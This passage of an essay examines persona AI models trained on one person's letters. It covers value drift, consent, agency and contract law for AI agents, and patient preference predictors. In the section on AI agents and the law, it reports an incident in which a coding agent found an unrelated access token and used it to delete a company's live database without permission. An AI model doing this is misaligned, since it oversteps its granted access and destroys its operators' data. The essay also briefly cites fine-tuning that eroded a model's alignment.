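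Another possible test is whether the person endorses the change. But the young nobleman would condemn it and the older one may approve of it, and a thoroughly corrupted man will usually approve of what he has become. Endorsement counts for more if he can describe fairly what he used to believe and say what was wrong with it. A model's endorsement counts for very little, because the training that changed its values may also have changed how it judges them. Berczi and colleagues found that a persona became harder to dislodge with more training, so its firmness may only reflect how long somebody trained it. Putting examples of ordinary assistant behaviour in the prompt recovered 68 per cent of the lost alignment after two passes through the Hitler facts, but only 14 per cent after five.

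Who made a change may matter, but it is more useful for deciding whether the change was permissible than for telling growth from corruption. We distrust values acquired through brainwashing more than those acquired by living, yet people also ruin their own characters, and good teachers improve other people's. If Ines asks her developer to add this year's letters, she has decided to change her own model, even if it turns out worse. She has made no such decision if the company alters it to please advertisers.

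It may be a mistake to look for growth in a persona model, because a change in its values makes it a better model of the person only if it corrects an error about her or follows a change in her. Suppose an update makes Ines's model more generous than she is. It may now be a better assistant, but it is a worse model of Ines. If Ines's own values change, a faithful model would have to follow, whether the change in her is growth or corruption.

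### Keeping the model and the person together

One remedy is for the developer to keep a fixed version, saving the weights, the prompt, the stored letters and the software that combines them, and to mark each reply with the version that produced it. Saving the weights alone wouldn't have helped Paul, whose weights never changed. A fixed version stops the losses from accumulating and gives Ines something to return to if an update goes wrong. It won't change when she changes her mind, so it should carry a dated label such as "Ines's view in March 2026", which may stay accurate long after she stops holding that view.

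Repeated measurement can catch drift in both the model and the person, provided that the developer compares each version of the model with the first. Suppose the developer instead rejects any update that keeps less than 90 per cent of the connections to the previous version. Every update in the example above would pass, because each keeps 95 per cent. If the comparison were with the first version, the third update would fail, since 0.95³ is about 86 per cent. Ines also has to answer the questions again, or the developer will mistake a change in her for an error in the model.

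Some of her answers will vary even if she hasn't changed her mind, so the developer has to allow for that. If she gives the same answers 80 per cent of the time after two weeks and 65 per cent after a year, she has probably changed her mind about some things, and the developer can ask her which.

The questions should also cover subjects absent from the new training data, because surprising side effects appear there. No list could cover every possible effect, but a language model might help choose the questions, since the one Ye and colleagues tested was much better than their researchers at predicting a dataset's effects. Fraile Navarro's results are a reason to also ask directly who is speaking, even if the letters sound normal.

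The third safeguard is for Ines to renew her permission. Her authorisation could name one version of the model and lapse after a year, or as soon as the developer changes anything, unless she signs again. This is roughly the opposite of the nobleman's document, which was meant to survive his change of mind. Renewal leaves the decision to Ines as she is now, and it takes little effort if all she has to do is sign.

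That is also its weakness, because people sign things without reading them. Ines would do better to review the answers that have changed since last year than the new training data, whose effects she is unlikely to foresee. If the model has begun telling her old colleagues that charity dinners are a fine idea, she can say whether she now agrees. If dementia takes away her ability to judge the answers, her family can keep the last version she approved and test it against the answers she gave then, but nobody can ask her whether she would still give them.

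## Whether a model can speak or consent for a living person

While Ines can still judge her model's answers, she can sign a renewal that allows it to write to her old colleagues. No test result can give it that permission. Her signature does not make the model any more accurate, so an account of a model's authority has to explain what the signature adds.

### Being her, knowing her, or having her permission

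A model's authority to speak for Ines might come from being Ines, from accurately predicting what she would say, or from having her permission.

Even if the animalists are wrong and the model is Ines, that doesn't settle whether it can consent for her. Suppose a buyer makes an offer for her house, and the model accepts it at the moment the woman in the armchair refuses. If both are Ines, she has accepted and refused the same offer, and their identity doesn't determine which answer counts. A rule that the woman's answer wins would settle the matter, but it would work just as well if the model were somebody else. Being Ines also isn't enough to make consent valid. If a robber makes her sign the deeds at knifepoint, he gets no right to the house, even though Ines signed them.

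Suppose a stranger trains a model on a woman's stolen letters until it imitates her perfectly, then uses it to order her a magazine about canals. She owes nothing for the magazine, even though she would have ordered it herself if she had known about it. If she likes it and decides to pay, she pays because she chose to, not because the model was right about her.

A lawyer, by contrast, can have authority to act for a client whose opinions he dislikes and whose everyday choices he can't predict. Suppose Ines authorises such a solicitor in writing to sign a contract for the sale of a flat she has inherited, at any price above £180,000. If he signs a contract on those terms, his signature commits her to the sale.

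The solicitor can sell Ines's flat because he has a mandate from her. A defender of the prediction account could say that his knowledge of what price she would take is what matters. But if Ines told her sister the same figure, her sister would know this just as well and still couldn't sell the flat.

The model's accuracy matters to whether Ines should give permission. If a developer told her that the model agreed with her 95 per cent of the time without having tested it, she could fairly say he got her permission by deceiving her.

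### Consent as something a person does

Consent is an act that changes what other people may do. When Ines tells her neighbour he can cut across her garden, he stops being a trespasser, even if he takes the same route as before. Philosophers call the ability to make such changes a normative power. They disagree about whether consent is a private decision or has to be communicated, but on either view it is something Ines does at a particular time.

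Consenting is different from wanting. Ines may hope her neighbour will trim her side of the hedge, yet never give him permission to do it. She may also lend him her car while wishing he hadn't asked. A model could identify her wishes correctly in both cases, but anyone who used them to infer whether she had consented would be wrong.

If an accurate prediction were enough, Ines would already have consented, before anyone asked her, to every bargain she would have accepted, including thousands she has never heard of. Asking her lets her refuse for a bad reason or for none, or agree when everyone expected her to refuse. Sometimes there is also no definite answer to predict, since people often change their answers within two weeks. If Ines would say yes on Monday and no on Thursday, a model can at most predict that her answer will change, while asking her on Monday settles the question.

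### What she would have agreed to

Hypothetical consent is the claim that someone would have agreed if asked. In the 1970s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticised its use in John Rawls's theory of justice, which relies on the principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. He argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all" rather than a weaker kind of contract.

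Dworkin imagines owning a painting without knowing what it is worth. On Monday he would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. It would be unfair to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday. A persona model makes it easy to claim that someone would have agreed. A buyer who had a model trained on Dworkin's letters up to Monday could show a court exactly what he would have said, in his own style, but this would give the buyer no more right to the painting.

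Dworkin also describes a poker game in which the players find, in the middle of a hand, that a card is missing. One player wants to abandon the hand, but another, who is winning, refuses. The first might naturally reply that the winner would have agreed before the game to abandon any hand with a card missing. Dworkin thinks the point of this reply is that the rule is so obviously fair that only somebody with money at stake would object to it. The reason to follow the rule is its fairness, not an agreement that the winner never made.

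A defender of hypothetical consent can point to emergencies. If water is pouring through Ines's ceiling while she is on a plane, her neighbour may break a window to get in, and it helps to justify him that she would have wanted it. This seems right, but it depends on her being out of reach. If she is standing on the lawn telling him to leave the window alone, he can't answer that she would normally have agreed. A living person who can pick up the telephone is seldom out of reach for long, so her model's forecast will rarely have this kind of force. (Patients who can't answer are a harder case.)

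### A signature machine or a forecast

An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature with a pen. If Ines reads and approves a letter and has an autopen sign it, the signature is hers even though she didn't write it herself. Her model does more than an autopen, because it chooses the answer as well as writing it down. But people already let machines act for them without approving each action. Ines decided once to pay her gas bill by standing order, and the order carries out that decision every month, even when she has forgotten about it.

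Whether the model's "yes" is her act therefore depends on what she arranged beforehand. Suppose she shows the model a publisher's offer for her letters and asks whether she would take it. If the model answers yes, that is a forecast she can ignore. But if she has told the publisher that the model accepts offers for her, and has connected the model to the publisher's contract system, the same answer from the same calculation commits her.

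The less a person could foresee when she authorized a model to act for her, the less plausible it is to call the result her decision. If she announces that she will stand by whatever the model agrees to, she is taking a risk. People may take risks with their own money, so her announcement can be enough for a purchase such as printer ink. But some acts, such as a kiss, require her agreement to that particular act at the time, and a model can't give it for her, whatever she signed beforehand.

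### Authority in the law of agency

Agency law applies when one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. An agent has actual authority to do something when the principal's words or conduct give him good reason to believe that she wants him to do it. This authority includes what she has told him to do and the ordinary steps needed to do it. For example, an estate agent told to sell a house may usually advertise it, but may not rent it to a friend.

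Apparent authority protects outsiders. Suppose Ines had run a shop, introduced a man to her suppliers as her manager, and privately told him never to spend more than £500. A supplier who didn't know about the limit could hold her to an order for £800. The supplier's belief that the manager could place the order has to be reasonable and come from something Ines said or did.

Because of that last requirement, a persona model can't acquire apparent authority just by being convincing. The stranger's model might deceive Ines's bank, sister and oldest friend, but none of them would be relying on anything she had done to present it as speaking for her. If she found out about the model and let it go on trading in her name, her silence might give it apparent authority.

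A principal can generally revoke actual authority whenever she likes, even if she promised not to, though she may have to pay for breaking the promise. Apparent authority can continue until outsiders have reason to know that the actual authority has ended. She can also ratify an unauthorised deal, which means adopting it afterwards as her own. An agent owes the principal loyalty, and may have to compensate an outsider if he claims authority he lacks.

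A language model can't pay compensation, and it has never agreed to be loyal to anyone. Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, concludes that AI software working without continuous supervision is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and is not the legal agent of either. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of DeMott's article, Mik (2026) agrees and complains that scholars and regulators treat software as a legal agent because the industry calls it an "agent".

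If DeMott is right, Ines can't give her model a mandate as she gave one to the solicitor. When she authorises it, she decides to use a tool in a certain way and to accept the results as her own, which is closer to setting up a standing order. She could still appoint her nephew as her agent and let him use the model on her behalf, and he would owe her the loyalty that the model can't.

### Contracts that software makes

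The rules on automated contracts treat software in much the same way. In the United States, the main ones come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, and New York has a similar law, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does. Under *Automated transaction*, Illinois's version of the central provision, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing.

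The Act's official commentary describes an electronic agent, despite the name, as a tool of the person who uses it. In the commentary's examples, an order counts as a person's own if she types her name on it, an employee with authority types it for her, or her computer sends the order automatically when stock runs low. The commentary also says that programs might one day act autonomously, and it leaves courts to adapt the definition.

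Contracts usually require an intention to make them, and a program may have none. According to the commentary, "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". Proskauer's lawyers point out that the developer programs the machine and the customer uses it, and the two may want different things. For example, a shopping program might favour a retailer that has a deal with the developer. If a persona model agrees to something on a subject that Ines's letters never mention, its answer may come from the base model's tendencies, and perhaps neither she nor the developer intended it. In that case, treating the contract as hers is mostly a way of deciding who bears the risk.

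Proskauer's lawyers imagine a customer who tells an AI tool to buy running shoes for under $100 and finds that it has spent £250. The customer may have to pay the shop and then try to recover the money from the developer. But in their terms, makers of early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the products did, and even required customers to cover claims arising from their use.

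The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) explains that automated systems are tools with no will or legal personality of their own, so the law has to attribute each action to a person. The parties can agree on a procedure for doing this. If they haven't, the action is attributed to whoever uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected.

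The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, the kind of contract and trade custom. It doesn't mention whose personality the system imitates. By these factors, if the stranger's mimic orders a magazine in Ines's name, the order counts as the stranger's.

Countries can also adopt an optional article that prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A user's surprise alone is not enough to escape a contract. UNCITRAL's working group considered a general rule for deciding what somebody intended when software acted for them, but decided to leave this to judges.

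### How the law treats AI agents in late 2026

Recent US developments have kept responsibility for AI agents' actions with people. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) describes software wallets that can negotiate terms and make payments without human intervention, and notes that existing US law can't hold the software responsible when something goes wrong. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court has interpreted hacking law similarly, so that a person can be liable for what an AI agent does but the agent can't. These rules assign blame, but they don't make a model's agreement binding on the person it resembles.

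*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson's refusal to treat AI agents as independent actors. Its main example is an accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent there ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The token made the deletion possible, but nobody had given the agent permission to delete anything. Similarly, if someone leaves her bank password where her persona model can find it, the model could use it without her permission.

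Software design can prevent some of this. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Riedl (2025) argues that ordinary engineering deals with several of the problems that agency law identifies, arguably more strongly than the law can discipline a human agent. Riedl emphasises client-server architecture, in which one program requests something and a separate one decides whether to provide it. For instance, Ines's bank could refuse any payment the model requested, however persuasive the request. This design enforces a limit well, but somebody still has to set the limit.

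European work is focusing on what businesses can agree in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) drafted standard terms, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The institute had not approved the draft when they released it in May. It covers only contracts between businesses, so it wouldn't help Ines sell her letters.

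### Permission to make a model, and owning one

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm address an earlier question than what a model may sign, which is whether anyone should have made it. They propose five conditions that together make a digital duplicate permissible. The person has to give informed consent to its creation and continuing use. The duplicate has to do at least a little good. Outsiders have to know they are dealing with a duplicate, and somebody has to take suitable steps to reduce the risks. Finally, the situation must not call for the real person, as an evening conversation with a spouse does.

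Under their standard of consent, the person should know who is making the duplicate and why, be able to try it before anyone else does, and be able to withdraw at any time. A planned change to its form or use requires fresh consent. They argue that making a duplicate of your boss to shout at for private fun is different from throwing darts at his picture, because a duplicate is harder to keep private and takes much more of his personal data. They expect the condition about risk to be the hardest to meet, because software is easy to copy and hard to destroy.

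Danaher and Nyholm don't claim that every condition is always necessary, and they aren't trying to say what a duplicate can commit someone to. DigiDan, the model of Dennett, appears to meet all five conditions, but it couldn't have signed a book contract for him.

In *Who Owns My AI Twin?*, Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026) go further than a right to consent and argue that people should be the moral and legal owners of their AI twins. They say property law recognises something as property if it has clear boundaries, one person has exclusive control of it, and it has value to that person. They compare the personal data to a ghost and the technology to its shell. Because the data gives the twin its boundaries and character, while the technology can be replaced, they conclude that the twin should belong to the person the data came from.

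They acknowledge that most American and European legal scholars have rejected ownership of data. They think this is partly because those scholars were discussing data in the abstract, at a time when nearly all of it was stored on companies' servers. They propose that people collect copies of their own data in a private store that only they can open, which would give the property a boundary and an owner in control.

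This works better for the store than for the twin. Jurcys and colleagues point out that a twin needs its platform every time it runs, unlike a mechanical watch, whose buyer can forget about the maker. They say ownership is an illusion if the company can cut the connection, so they want people to be able to move their twins between platforms. Even if Ines could move her twin, much of its behaviour would still come from the base model, which she doesn't own. An archive of messages also contains the words of other people, who have as good a claim to them as the collector does.

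Owning her twin would give Ines a strong reason to object if a company rented it out, but it wouldn't explain why the twin could speak for her. If she went bankrupt and a creditor took the twin, he would own it, but nobody would think he could now consent on her behalf. She could also authorise a twin to speak for her even if a company owned it entirely, just as she can authorise a solicitor.

### Who answers for what the model does

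Karpus and Strasser argue that if our replicas are extensions of us, we have grounds to claim at least part of what they produce, but we should also accept responsibility for its effects. They think this applies at least to people who consented to having a replica made. They also say that companies build most replicas and largely determine what they can do, so the designers should share the responsibility.

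Consent to a replica's creation seems too broad a test of responsibility for what it does. Ines agreed to a model that writes to old colleagues. If the developer connects it to a share-dealing account without telling her, she shouldn't be responsible for the trades. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for the uses she set up and could supervise, and the developer for changes made without her knowledge. The stranger would be responsible for whatever the mimic trained on stolen letters does.

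Having to honour a contract is also different from being at fault. UNCITRAL's guide treats whose action something was and who is liable for its consequences as separate questions. Ines might have to keep an appointment that her model made even if she had taken reasonable care.

### The charity dinner

Suppose Ines gives her model a second written permission. It may accept invitations to talk to bookkeeping students, for a fee of at least £150, but it may not agree to spend her money. She puts a notice on her website saying that her model handles invitations. In April a college asks her to speak to its students for £200, and the model accepts. The talk turns out to be at a charity's fund-raising dinner for its donors, which is the sort of event she disapproves of.

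The invitation falls within the scope of Ines's permission, since it is for the right audience at an acceptable fee and nothing in the permission excludes dinners. If she had given her nephew the same instructions, he should still have declined. An agent has to interpret instructions in light of what he knows about the principal, and her nephew has often heard what she thinks of charity dinners. A faithful model would have turned the dinner down for the same reason. Fidelity is useful here because no written permission can list everything, and a model that shares her values can fill the gaps sensibly. But the college knew only what it learned from the website, so Ines will probably have to give the talk or cancel on whatever terms the contract allows.

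Suppose the contract also requires Ines to buy a table for £400, which the model had no permission to agree to. If the website mentioned no limits, the college could argue that it reasonably relied on her announcement. It couldn't argue this if every message from the model stated that the model couldn't agree to payments. The optional UNCITRAL article would lead to a similar result, because Ines couldn't reasonably have expected the purchase and the college ought to have known that she didn't. Karpus and Strasser would like replicas to disclose that they are digital and how strongly they are connected to the person. A plain statement of what the model may agree to would be more useful to the college.

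In February the model would have refused the dinner. The developer updated it in March without telling Ines, and the new version no longer turns down such events. If her permission named the February version, the March version acted without permission. The college couldn't have known about the update, since the messages came from the same address in the same voice. Under the UNCITRAL rules the acceptance would still be hers, even if it was unexpected, because she put the system to this use. The optional article wouldn't help her either, unless the college had reason to suspect that something was wrong. Her complaint is against the developer. The Model Law doesn't affect such claims, but she may have signed them away in the terms of service. She would have a better case if her contract had required her approval for every update.

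**Revocation.** Ines reads the acceptance on Tuesday and withdraws her permission that afternoon. This prevents future commitments but doesn't undo the one made on Monday. If she still goes to the dinner and takes the fee, she will probably have ratified the whole contract, including the table. To make the withdrawal effective, she has to take down the notice on her website and write to anyone who has dealt with the model, because they may otherwise keep relying on it.

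Ines also has to stop the software. A human agent knows to stop when he hears that he has lost his job, but the model will keep accepting invitations until somebody cuts off its access to her email, and a second copy on another server will continue after that. If the developer had built the booking system to check her permission before sending each acceptance, one change would have stopped every copy that used it. Without such a check, Ines has to find the copies one by one and be well enough to notice that they are still sending acceptances.

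## Deciding for a patient who can no longer decide

Ines can stop her model only while she is well enough to understand what it is doing. Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make a key decision about their treatment when one is needed.

When a patient can no longer decide, clinicians and relatives follow a widely accepted order. They first follow any instructions she left, either in conversations with her doctors or in a written advance directive. If she left none, a surrogate, usually a close relative, tries to decide as she would have, which is called substituted judgment. If nobody knows her well enough for that, the surrogate chooses whatever would benefit her most. Most people never write a directive, and many directives don't cover the illness the patient turns out to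 have, so a lot depends on how well surrogates guess what she would have wanted.

### How well surrogates guess

Researchers usually measure surrogates' accuracy by describing an illness to someone who can still decide, asking which treatment they would want, and having a relative predict the answer. In a systematic review that Funer and Hempeler cite, surrogates were wrong in about a third of cases. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. Both can be right. If surrogates got 84 per cent of easy questions and 52 per cent of hard ones right, they would score 68 per cent overall in a study with equal numbers of each, although hospitals most need their help with the hard ones.

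*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. A daughter may remember exactly what her mother said five years ago and still be wrong about what her mother would want now. Many surrogates feel guilty after making these decisions, and some patients have no surrogate.

### From similar patients to the patient herself

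In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical remedy. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public which treatments they would want in various illnesses, and record each person's age, sex, religion, education and other characteristics. A program would learn which characteristics go with which preferences. When a patient lost capacity, staff would enter her characteristics, and the program would estimate what she would choose.

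Earp and colleagues describe a patient, S, a 26-year-old woman whose brain was deprived of oxygen when her heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Rid and Wendler's program might estimate that most young women of her background would refuse it. Critics object that this is a fact about other women. S is unlikely to have based her decision on her age and insurance status, and she may belong to the minority who would want the feeding.

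Earp and colleagues propose a persona model for such cases, the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor (P4). Developers would fine-tune a language model on S's emails, medical records, recorded conversations with doctors and answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses. They could give the medical material more weight by repeating it more often during training. The P4 would estimate which treatment S would want, how strongly, and how much say she would give her family. It might predict that S, unlike most women her age, would want the feeding to continue.

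Earp and colleagues think this would respect S's former autonomy better, because the prediction would be based on what she valued and chose when she could still decide. If she had often written that she would want every chance of recovery, the model could base its prediction on that instead of on the average for her age group. But this only works if her data determines the answer. Starke and Jox warn that a fine-tuned model could instead give the most common view in its original training data. In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem, since developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning overrides the base model. Peng and colleagues' tests of digital twins suggest that the problem is serious.

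It also matters whether the model predicts what a patient would have chosen or which treatment fits his deeper values. Suppose a man would have refused an intravenous drug only because needles terrified him. Earp and colleagues think a P4 should still favour the drug, because it should identify treatment that fits his deeper values, even when he would have chosen something else. This is humane, but competent patients are allowed to refuse an injection because they hate needles. Whoever builds the P4 would have to decide which of a patient's predicted refusals to treat as lapses from his deeper values.

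Annoni doubts that such tools serve autonomy at all. He argues in BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024) that respecting someone's autonomy takes more than giving them the "right" treatment. He would justify the tools on other grounds, such as honouring the patient's identity and making the decision easier for surrogates to bear. That defence seems safer, because S has not made the choice even if a tool accurately predicts what S would choose.

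### The first prototype and later tests

Starke and Jox are critics of the P4, but they went on to build a predictor with several colleagues. Their paper, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), describes the first machine-learning version of Rid and Wendler's idea. Using data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing, the researchers trained three models to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, one used information that medical records are likely to contain, and one used richer information about the person's preferences.

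To test a model, the researchers divided the participants into five groups, trained it on four and predicted the answers of the fifth, then repeated this until they had predicted every group. The best average accuracy was 70.6 per cent. All three models did better than the participants' partners, who were about 58 per cent accurate according to *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of Code & Cure, a podcast by an AI researcher and an emergency doctor.

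The personal information seems to have helped, since the podcast's hosts recall that the demographic model scored above 60 per cent and the personalised one above 70. But they also report that basic facts such as age and sex were stronger predictors than medical history or personal values. The prototype learned from survey answers, so its results can't show how well a model trained on one person's letters would do. As with Park and colleagues' simulations, we would also need to know how well a program that always predicted the most common answer would have done.

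Many partners in the comparison answered that they didn't know, and the podcast's doctor suspects that the couples hadn't talked about it. An ordinary conversation might close much of the gap.

Tests with language models have produced similar figures, but for synthetic patients. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, used answers from people with a history of cancer to generate 50 such patients. Each made 48 choices between treatments that differed in cost, expected survival and limits on health. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy.

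In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a study from May 2026, the same team had GPT-4 predict which of two donor kidneys each of 605 synthetic patients would accept. It was right 75.5 per cent of the time after seeing one earlier choice by the patient, and 80.0 per cent after seeing five. GPT-4 therefore achieved most of its accuracy with very little information about the individual. Synthetic patients are also easier to predict in one respect, because the statistical model that generates them gives each one fixed preferences, while a real patient's preferences can change out of fear or after seeing a friend die.

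A team at the National University of Singapore, where Earp works, is now developing P4. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes it as a "patient co-pilot" that learns how someone weighs comfort, independence and length of life by taking them through scenarios. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7 per cent of the time. In a related study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an agent over five scenarios to make such decisions for them, and 9 of them revised at least one stated preference along the way. After a scenario led her to see CPR as a burden, one participant sharply lowered two of the ratings she had given the agent. The researchers concluded that the participants and the agent influenced each other.

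If using the system helps a person form a preference, a later prediction that matches that preference is weak evidence that the system could predict the wishes of someone who had never used it. Being prompted to think may still help the user more than an accurate prediction would.

### What the critics say

Starke and Jox object that a model can't grasp the patient's personal reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what counts as understanding, and that a P4's prediction can come with a reason for people to assess. For example, the output might cite a 1990 email in which a patient called John described a friend's father who couldn't communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to be kept alive like that. This is a relevant reason, though not a decisive one. But its weight depends on the email, and a language model can make up an email that sounds like John, so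 his family would need to see the original.

Marchegiani argues that the P4 is unnecessary if John's records contain evidence about the decision, because his family can read it, and unhelpful if they don't, because the model then has to rely on what people in general tend to want. Marchegiani makes the same objection to the proposal to give medical material more weight in training, since developers who already know which documents matter could hand them over. The search tool Marchegiani favours would sort the patient's own statements into those for and against a treatment.

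The dilemma is hard to escape when one clear statement settles the matter, but often the evidence is many weak hints. S may have written about her faith, her fear of being a burden and a cousin who recovered from a coma, without ever mentioning tube feeding. A search tool would leave relatives to infer from these hints what she would have wanted, and relatives often guess wrong. Sorting the statements also takes interpretation, because the cousin's recovery could be evidence that S would want tube feeding or could be irrelevant to her case. A better design might show a prediction beside the passages that support it, and give no prediction when no passages support one.

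Critics also worry that people often show a polished version of their lives on social media. Earp and colleagues answer that developers can use other sources, that patients should say in advance which data they want left out, and that some people express themselves more openly online than in person. They add, correctly, that people also try to make a good impression when they discuss future care with doctors. But a woman talking to her doctor knows that her answer may affect her treatment, whereas she doesn't expect anyone to act on a joke she makes online about pulling the plug.

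Nobody can fully check a prediction about an incapacitated patient. She can't confirm it at the time, and she may die before she can. If she recovers, her illness may have changed her views, in some cases so much that Earp and colleagues question whether she would still be the same person. They suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some close to losing capacity, and comparing each predictor with human surrogates on the same questions.

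At Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, a researcher named Ahmad is preparing to test models on patients' records. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, he can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives. This could bias the results because, if doctors follow patients' wishes, those who would refuse life-saving treatment are the least likely to be alive to question.

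The remaining worry is that the model will displace the family. Bioethicists including Blumenthal-Barby fear that exhausted relatives will find it hard to resist a direct, numerical answer. Earp and colleagues would make the tool optional, offer families counselling, and leave people responsible for the decision. They also see an advantage when the model and the family disagree. If a son wants to stop treatment and the model predicts that his mother would want to continue, he may have to explain whether he is thinking about her wishes or about the cost. Asking him could be useful, but it could also be cruel if he knew his mother well and can't prove it.

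### Advising a surrogate and replacing one

Rid and Wendler imagined three roles for their predictor. It could be an aid to discussion, a weak default that staff follow unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. Only the first is plainly advice. A weak default would settle the decision if a husband were too upset to say anything, and a strong default would settle it even if he objected but could not give a compelling reason.

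Others have proposed giving an algorithm the authority to decide for a patient who has no legally authorised surrogate. A prediction may be the only information anyone has about what she would want, and it would be foolish to ignore it. But a doctor or a court can consider it without letting the model decide. The model's authority would have to come from the patient's permission, and S never gave any.

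Surveys show broad support for using predictors as advice. In one survey of 1,169 people, 78.9 per cent would want a predictor to contribute to decisions if a car accident left them incapacitated (cited in Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*). In a smaller study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates were in favour. Some participants feared that hospitals would use predictors to limit expensive treatment. Support for consulting a predictor doesn't show that any particular patient would let its prediction determine their treatment.

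Ines could give more definite permission. An ordinary agent's authority usually ends when the principal loses capacity, but many legal systems let people appoint someone whose authority continues. Ines could appoint her daughter and ask her to consult the model without being bound by it.

Ines could also use the model to write an advance directive. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a P4 could draft one for someone to correct and approve while still competent. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". When Ines signs the draft, she makes a decision, and her daughter no longer has to infer one. Funer and Hempeler therefore want developers to put at least as much effort into helping people plan as into predicting what they would have wanted. Earp and colleagues reply that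 decades of campaigns have failed to get most people to write directives, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning affects decisions at the end of life.

*Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025) notes that no predictor had entered clinical use in the 18 years since researchers first proposed one. The paper attributes this to the habit of designing predictors to replace advance directives, using a few general preferences meant to apply everywhere. A tool has to fit the way doctors and families work, and after a severe brain injury, for instance, they may have to make decisions under time pressure.

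### Margo's directive

Even a signed directive can be hard to carry out. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She read mysteries, though her place in the book jumped from day to day, and she painted nearly the same picture again and again. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagines that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had dementia, and he asks what we should do. The question would arise if, for example, she now had pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

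Dworkin would say that following the document respects Margo's autonomy. He distinguishes experiential interests (in enjoying things) from critical interests (in living the kind of life one believes to be good). Margo enjoys her painting, but she can no longer think about her life as a whole. Dworkin holds that she still has critical interests, much as a sleeping parent still has an interest in her children's success. He also thinks we should respect people's choices mainly because choosing lets them shape their lives according to their own character, whether or not they choose wisely. Margo had that ability when she signed the document but has since lost it. He accepts that we might find it unforgivable to let a happy woman die, but he thinks that if we treat her for that reason, we should admit that we are overriding her autonomy.

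The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that Dworkin gives the document too much power. The woman who signed it had to imagine dementia from the outside, perhaps as unrelieved misery, and she can't revise her decision now that her dementia has turned out to include happy afternoons. Dresser adds that many people care little about the overall shape of their lives. Above all, Margo now has an interest in continuing to paint, and she would lose that by dying. Dresser would base the decision mainly on how treatment would affect the patient as she is now.

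Some of Dresser's objections apply only to poorly informed directives. If Margo had nursed her mother through ten contented years of dementia and still signed the directive, she would have known what she was refusing, but the directive would still conflict with her present happiness. Dworkin and Dresser disagree about whether something can still be bad for Margo because of values she no longer holds or understands.

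The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska qualifies Dworkin's view by arguing that many people with dementia can still value things as well as enjoy them. If Margo is proud of her paintings and thinks it important to finish them, she has current values that a surrogate should take seriously. Staff could learn this only by spending time with her.

### Whose values the model would impose

Dresser also asks whether the patient is still the same person. If being the same person over time depends on psychological connections, and dementia has destroyed most of them, the woman who signed the document and the woman with pneumonia may be different people, and the document would be one person's instruction to let another die.

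Suppose Ines has advanced dementia and no longer knows her children's names, but she enjoys the radio and laughs at the neighbour's dog. She never wrote an advance directive, but at 68 she told her sister in a letter that she would rather be let go if she could ever no longer add up a column of figures. Now she has pneumonia, and a model trained on her letters predicts that she would refuse antibiotics.

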